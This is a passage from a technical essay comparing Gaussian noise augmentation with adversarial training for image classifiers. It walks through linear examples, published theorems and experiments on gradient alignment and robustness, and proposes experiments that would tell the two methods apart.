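These are the weights from noise training, with λ in place of σ². The direction of w is the same whether training minimises cross-entropy or the error rate. Every radius below ‖μ‖ corresponds to exactly one noise level. At larger radii, an attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.1), and let the two features be independent with variances 1 and 0.001. The second feature is like a faint pattern that hardly varies between photographs of the same class. Its class means differ by only 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.03, so an ordinary classifier relies on it almost entirely.

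| Training | Weights, up to scale | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 100) | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Noise with σ = 0.5, or attacks of length 0.22 | (0.8, 0.40) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Attacks that change each feature by 0.1 | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.2% |

Noise and attacks lead to the same weights, but they reduce the weight of the faint feature in different ways. Noise makes the feature unreliable by raising its variance from 0.001 to 0.251. The attack leaves the variance at 0.001 but moves the class mean from 0.1 to 0.0004, so the feature is almost the same in both classes.

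The match depends on measuring attacks by Euclidean length. If an attacker can instead change each feature by up to r, as in the per-pixel attacks common in adversarial training, the weight of a feature with positive mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ is proportional to (μᵢ − r)/vᵢ when μᵢ > r, and zero otherwise. At r = 0.05 the weights are (0.95, 50), so the classifier still relies mainly on the faint feature, but at r = 0.1 that feature's weight is zero. Gaussian noise never eliminates the faint feature, because its weight, 0.1/(0.001 + σ²), is positive at every noise level.

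The linear case suggests that Gaussian noise and adversarial training work through the same mechanism for Euclidean attacks and through partly overlapping mechanisms for per-pixel attacks. But a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so the attacker always moves in the same direction. Attacks on a neural network differ from image to image, and the network can respond to them in ways a linear classifier cannot.

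### Where the optimal classifiers differ

If a classifier can represent any function, the two kinds of training no longer have matching optima. Suppose there are two equally common images, u and v, each within the attacker's reach of the other. People label u "dog" 60% of the time and v "dog" 90% of the time. Pang and colleagues write the adversarial loss as

R = E[ max over x′ of KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′) ) ],

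where p gives the true label probabilities, q gives the classifier's, and x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x. A classifier that gives the true probabilities has a loss of 0.27, because the attacker can replace u with v and v with u. A classifier that answers 75% for both images has a loss of 0.06, which is the minimum. Adversarial training has removed the entire difference between u and v. If the images are a distance of 1 apart and σ = 0.5, the optimum of noise training is 64% at u and 86% at v, which preserves most of the difference.

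Pang and colleagues found the same flattening when they trained a small network on 60,000 examples of a one-dimensional, two-class problem, using attacks that could move each input by up to 1. The network's probabilities did not converge to the true ones. They note that a formula for the adversarial optimum is hard to derive even for simple distributions like this.

When the classes lie further apart than the attacks can reach, the adversarial loss leaves much of the classifier undetermined. In the earlier example with clean values +1 and −1, if attacks can move a value by up to 0.5, the loss is close to zero for any classifier that is nearly certain of +1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and nearly certain of −1 between −1.5 and −0.5. Its probabilities can follow any curve between −0.5 and 0.5, and they can be almost flat at the data. With Gaussian noise of level 0.5, however, the best classifier has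 log-odds of 8x, which have a slope of 8 everywhere.

Photographs of a truck and a dog are usually much further apart than twice the radius of a typical attack, so a perfect adversarially trained classifier could have almost no gradient at its training photographs. Real ones have informative gradients, which must therefore come from the network's design, the course of training or the failure to reach the minimum of the training loss. This counts against explaining the gradients of both methods by a shared optimum. The exact optimum of noise training on a finite training set doesn't explain useful gradients either, because its gradients point to individual training photographs, so useful gradients depend on how the network generalises in both methods.

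### A theorem about adversarial gradients

Pang and colleagues attempted to connect adversarial training directly to the gradient of the true posterior. They first defined a loss that has the posterior as its optimum, by comparing the classifier with the true probabilities at the altered image instead of the original one. In the version that the theorem concerns, this loss is

S = E[ max over x′ of Σ_y |p(y|x′) − q(y|x′)| ].

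Let Y be the most probable class at x, and let S₀ be the value of S without attacks. The theorem assumes that the classifier gives Y too low a probability and every other class too high a probability. For a small radius r,

S = S₀ + 2r E‖ ∇p(Y|x) − ∇q(Y|x) ‖∗ + smaller terms.

The norm ‖·‖∗ is the Euclidean length if the attack's Euclidean length is limited, and the sum of absolute values if the change to each pixel is limited. Reducing the second term brings the classifier's gradient closer to the true gradient.

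The proof uses the fact that a small attack can raise any smooth function by about r times the norm of its gradient. Here the function is a sum of absolute differences. Under the assumption, the difference for Y is positive and all the others are negative, so the gradient of the sum is the gradient of the difference for Y minus the gradients of the others. Probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the differences add up to zero. The other classes together therefore contribute exactly as much as Y does, which gives the factor of 2.

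Pang and colleagues point out that the assumption is trivially true when the true label is certain, as it is in standard training data. But if the label is also certain throughout a neighbourhood of x, the true gradient ∇p is zero there. The second term only shrinks the classifier's gradient in that case, so it cannot explain why the remaining gradient looks like a truck.

There is also a gap between S and the loss that adversarial training minimises. Pang and colleagues bridge it with the inequality

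|S − C| ≤ √(2R).

C is the largest change an attacker can cause in the true probabilities, averaged over images. If the adversarial loss R falls to zero, S therefore approaches C, not zero. In the example with images u and v, C is 0.6 and S is 0.30 at the adversarial optimum, although a classifier that outputs the true probabilities would have S = 0.

These two limitations reinforce each other. If C is zero, the true probabilities are constant within the attacker's reach, so the classifier's target gradient is zero. If C is positive, making R very small moves the classifier away from the true posterior. Pang and colleagues observed this in a version of their one-dimensional problem with a different distance measure, where S fell at first but rose once the adversarial loss was below C, about 0.12. They recommend stopping adversarial training early to avoid this overfitting. The theorem therefore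 supports alignment with an informative gradient during part of training at most.

They also displayed the gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and marked the 10% of pixels with the largest derivatives. These pixels followed the shapes of objects. This result is consistent with learning the posterior's gradient, but also with any process that removes sensitivity to fine texture.

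### Sensitivity along and across the surface

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from measuring how sensitive classifiers are to input changes in different directions. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using three main methods: Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training against Euclidean attacks, and a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. They varied the strength of each method and repeated training with ten random seeds.

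To estimate the data manifold, they trained an autoencoder that compresses each photograph to 128 numbers. Changing each number slightly gives 128 directions along the manifold at each photograph. They then split random perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and measured how much each kind changed the classifier's probabilities for perturbations of the same length.

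Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive across the surface than along it. As robustness training became stronger, sensitivity across the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it hardly changed. Sensitivity along the surface fell only with very strong training, and accuracy dropped sharply at the same point. All three methods showed this pattern.

This is surprising at first, because none of the methods treats the two kinds of direction differently. Srinivas and colleagues explain it by the combination with the classification loss. Writing the gradient as the sum of a part along the surface and a perpendicular part splits the penalty into

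λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇_along f‖² + λ‖∇_across f‖².

The classifier has to react to some changes along the surface to tell classes apart, so reducing the first term tends to raise the classification loss. Reducing the second term does not, because training images do not vary across the surface.

As in the earlier two-pixel example, training with noise removes a classifier's dependence on any pixel that is always zero in clean images. Training with Euclidean attacks or the gradient penalty would do the same for a linear classifier. Srinivas and colleagues make a similar argument for linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, where the best weights are a weighted sum of training images. If the images lie in a linear subspace, the weights therefore do too.

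Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the argument for neural networks. The argument also assumes that information useful for classification never lies across the surface. This assumption fails if the classes lie on parallel surfaces.

Being insensitive to moving off the surface also does not determine the gradient along it. Two classifiers trained on different labellings of the same surface could both ignore changes off the surface and still have opposite gradients along it. The shared mechanism therefore explains why gradients lose much of their visual noise, but the features of a truck have to come from the labels and the rest of the training.

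### What similarity to a score can show

For all three methods, similarity to a diffusion model's score also rose and then fell, as described earlier. It peaked at an intermediate strength, when the network was still accurate but had become less sensitive across the surface than along it. Srinivas and colleagues call the networks around this peak "Bayes-aligned" and those beyond it "excessively robust". Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels.

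The similar curves support a shared mechanism, but the score is an imperfect substitute for the ideal classifier's gradient because it includes what the classes have in common. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues compared networks with both unconditional and class-conditional scores and saw no qualitative difference. This suggests that their measure depends largely on properties that the gradients share with natural images in general, and less on the features that separate classes.

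They justify the substitution by arguing that the score and the ideal gradient both lie along the data manifold. A noisy score generally does not. In the earlier example of data on a circle, the score at a point on the circle has length about 0.55 at σ = 0.5 and is perpendicular to the circle.

The similarity measure, LPIPS, agrees well with human judgements of photographs, but here it was applied to gradients. It might score two gradients as similar because both are smooth and follow the same outlines, even if they would change the photograph in different ways. The curves therefore cannot show whether noise training and adversarial training produce the same gradient.

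Srinivas and colleagues also tested what a classifier ignores by placing the letter "A" at random above or below a handwritten digit and training networks to recognise the digit. The letter contains no information about the label, so it cancels in the gradient of the ideal noise-trained classifier. They then added noise to either the letter or the digit. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and this relative effect was much smaller still in an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training thus strengthened a property that the score difference has by construction. This is evidence that the effects of adversarial training and noise training overlap, although the comparison did not include a network trained on noise.

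### Training on score differences without attacks

If robustness and aligned gradients have a common cause, directly training a classifier to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the cross-entropy:

λ Σ_y [ 1 − cos( ∇f_y(x), g(x, y) ) ].

Here f_y is the network's output for class y, g(x, y) is a chosen target for its gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the target. The added term therefore constrains only the direction of each gradient. Training uses only the original images, without noise or attacks.

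For their main version, Ganz and colleagues used a diffusion model to compute the target as the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. This difference is the ideal gradient of a noise-trained classifier. They chose medium noise levels because strong noise makes the targets unrelated to the photograph and weak noise makes them meaningless to a person. They also tried simpler targets that point from the photograph to an arbitrary training image of the target class, the average image of that class, or the nearest image from a limited sample of the class.

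The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that Chen and colleagues also used on diffusion classifiers.

| Training | No attack | Length up to 0.5 | Pixel change up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient toward one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradient toward the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
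| Gradient toward the nearest image of the class | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Gradient toward the score difference | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean attacks | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel attacks | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

The network trained with score differences as targets was nearly as robust to Euclidean attacks as the adversarially trained networks, even though it wasn't trained on any attacks. This robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. Against per-pixel attacks, it did slightly better than the network trained on Euclidean attacks and far worse than the one trained on per-pixel attacks.

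The linear calculation fits this pattern, because Gaussian noise matches Euclidean attacks, while per-pixel attacks remove weak features. Ganz and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the cosine in their loss is a Euclidean measure.

However, even a gradient toward one arbitrary image per class gave 46.6% accuracy under Euclidean attacks, so much of the robustness doesn't depend on accurate score differences. If a class output's gradient always points to a fixed image, the output depends only on the distance to that image, and the network in effect compares each photograph with a template for each class. The outputs of such a classifier don't fluctuate over small distances, which may explain most of its robustness. The score difference added 8 to 13 percentage points under Euclidean attacks, and somewhat more under per-pixel attacks.

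The results also depend on the network and the amount of data. With a vision transformer, which usually needs many training images, score differences gave 85.8% accuracy on clean images and 61.0% under Euclidean attacks. Adversarial training against Euclidean attacks gave 72.8% and 43.0%. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training photographs, a ResNet-18 reached 74.8% and 66.0% with score differences, and 55.0% and 46.0% with adversarial training.

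A diffusion model can supply information about natural images that an adversarially trained network has to learn from scratch, which may explain part of this advantage. But the class average uses no diffusion model, and it also beat adversarial training on STL, with 58.9% accuracy under Euclidean attacks. Adversarial training seems to do poorly when data are scarce, so these comparisons are weaker evidence for the value of the score than they appear.

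Networks trained on score differences were more accurate than adversarially trained networks under attacks stronger than those in the usual tests. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the permitted attack length to 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.4% with score differences, 18.8% after adversarial training against Euclidean attacks of length 0.5, and 25.3% after adversarial training against per-pixel attacks. Adversarial training with a larger radius would improve accuracy under these stronger attacks but lower accuracy on clean images.

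Combining the methods also helped. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training against Euclidean attacks raised accuracy under those attacks from 60.8% to 61.7%, and under per-pixel attacks from 19.6% to 23.5%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on a larger network, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under per-pixel attacks and from 57.4% to 62.7% under Euclidean attacks. These gains suggest that adversarial training had not already given the networks the gradient of a noisy posterior, since otherwise the extra term should have changed little. The gains were smaller for the attacks that each network had trained on, as one would expect if the score difference provided some protection that adversarial training had not.

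Ganz and colleagues found that a larger λ increased both robustness and the visual quality of the changes. This supports a connection between the two, but a larger λ also constrains the gradient more strongly in every other respect, so the result does not isolate the effect of human-like features.

These experiments suggest that having the ideal gradient of a noise-trained classifier is nearly enough to make a network robust to Euclidean attacks. If networks trained on noise are much less robust in practice, the likely reason is that training with cross-entropy on noisy images does not bring their gradients close enough to this ideal. This inference is uncertain because Ganz and colleagues imposed the gradient at clean images, while noise training evaluates the loss at noisy ones.

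### Errors under noise and errors under attack

The flat-boundary calculation behind the certified radius also connects random noise with attacks. If a share e of the noisy copies of an image fall on the wrong side of the boundary, it is at a distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − e)

from the image. With σ = 0.1 and e = 1%, this is about 0.23.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that this prediction was close to the distance at which attacks on image classifiers first caused an error. They concluded that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon, and that the two kinds of robustness should improve together.

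The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, for a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error. It does not guarantee that the clean image is that close to one. For example, if all errors lay outside a large sphere around the clean image, half of the noisy copies could be errors while the clean image was far from any of them. The agreement that Ford and colleagues measured therefore reflects the networks they tested, not geometry alone.

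Their result supports a common mechanism for robustness, but the same formula shows why the two training methods differ in strength. To move a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, training with σ = 0.1 would have to reduce the error rate from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. Long before the error rate is that low, almost every noisy training image is on the correct side of the boundary and adds very little to the loss. But an attack of length 0.5 finds an error at every training step until the boundary is more than 0.5 away.

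Stronger noise pushes more copies of an image across distant decision boundaries. At σ = 0.5, a boundary at distance 0.5 causes errors in 16% of noisy copies, so training includes many of these errors. However, stronger noise also hides more of the image. In the Gaussian example, too, the noise level corresponding to attacks of length 0.22 was 0.5, more than twice the attack length.

Noise can also miss errors in narrow regions. Suppose an error region begins at a distance of σ from the clean image in one direction but extends only σ/2 to either side of it in each of 20 other directions. Random noise lands in the region less than once in a billion draws, while an attacker needs only one step of length σ. Adversarial training would find and correct this error, which noise training would almost certainly leave in place. Narrow regions were probably not the main source of errors in the networks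 studied by Ford and colleagues, because the flat boundary predicted the distances there well, but they may become more important once noise training has removed the common errors.

Averaging over noise at test time protects against narrow regions, because almost none of the noisy samples fall in them. A network trained on noise but used without averaging lacks this protection, so its worst-case robustness can be much weaker than the corresponding smoothed classifier's. Even with averaging, Gaussian augmentation is not the best way to train the base network. Salman and colleagues increased certified robustness by training on attacks as well as noise. Kaur and colleagues cite two other groups that increased it with stability training, which trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image. Stability training uses random noise without attacks, so part of the weakness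 of Gaussian augmentation comes from its loss function rather than from the lack of attacks.

The evidence from generated images is less clear. Adding adversarial attacks to Gaussian noise training made little visible difference to the images that Kaur and colleagues generated, but it improved images made with classifier guidance.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

These results best fit a partial overlap between Gaussian noise training and adversarial training. Both reduce sensitivity across the data manifold, but they have different optima. Per-pixel attacks also have effects that Gaussian noise lacks, and training with noise leaves errors that attacks would find. Two kinds of experiment could measure the overlap more precisely.

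One way to compare Gaussian noise with adversarial training would be to use the internal features of robust networks. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to morph one picture into another along the shortest path, and compared several ways of measuring the path's length. When they used the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, the pictures faded, their lighting shifted and their class changed abruptly. When they used the features of a robust ResNet-50, the transitions were smooth and each picture along the path looked plausible.

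They also used these paths to make counterfactual images of animals. Their method had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best earlier method. When the distance was computed with a robust network's features, the gap was much larger, with scores of 9.1 and 28.3. The new method used different features, but it was also the only one that optimised a whole path. The morphing comparison is cleaner because only the measure of length changed, but Zaher and colleagues judged it by eye. Repeating it with two networks of the same design, one trained only on Gaussian noise and the other only on attacks, would test whether the same changes are small in both networks' features.

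A more decisive experiment would change how common certain images are without changing which images exist. The gradient of the noisy posterior depends on these frequencies. Suppose class A contains only the values 0.8 and 1.2, class B contains only −1, and σ = 0.5. At x = 0, the gradient of the log-odds toward A is 7.2 if 90% of class A has the value 0.8, and 8.2 if 90% has the value 1.2. For adversarial training with a radius of 0.5, this change does not affect the optimum. Perturbations of that size cannot make the two classes overlap, so the same classifiers can bring the loss close to zero in both cases.

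With images, one could write a program that draws simple objects and controls the frequency of each colour and shape. One could then compute the exact denoiser for each class and the ideal gradient. The noise has to be strong enough to leave the varied property uncertain, since the ideal gradient hardly depends on frequencies at low noise. One would train networks of the same design on both versions of the data with Gaussian noise, Euclidean attacks, per-pixel attacks or a gradient penalty, at strengths that give equal accuracy on clean images. One would then compare gradients of the log-odds, which exclude the component of the logits that cross-entropy leaves undetermined, and take them without averaging over noise to isolate the effect of training.

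If the noise-trained network's gradient moved with the ideal one and the adversarially trained network's did not, the two methods would be learning different things, even if their pictures looked similar. If both moved by the same amount, adversarial training would be capturing information about the density that its loss does not require, which would strongly support a shared mechanism in how networks learn. If the adversarially trained network's gradient moved under Euclidean attacks but much less under per-pixel attacks, that would favour partial overlap and match the difference between the two kinds of attack in the linear case.
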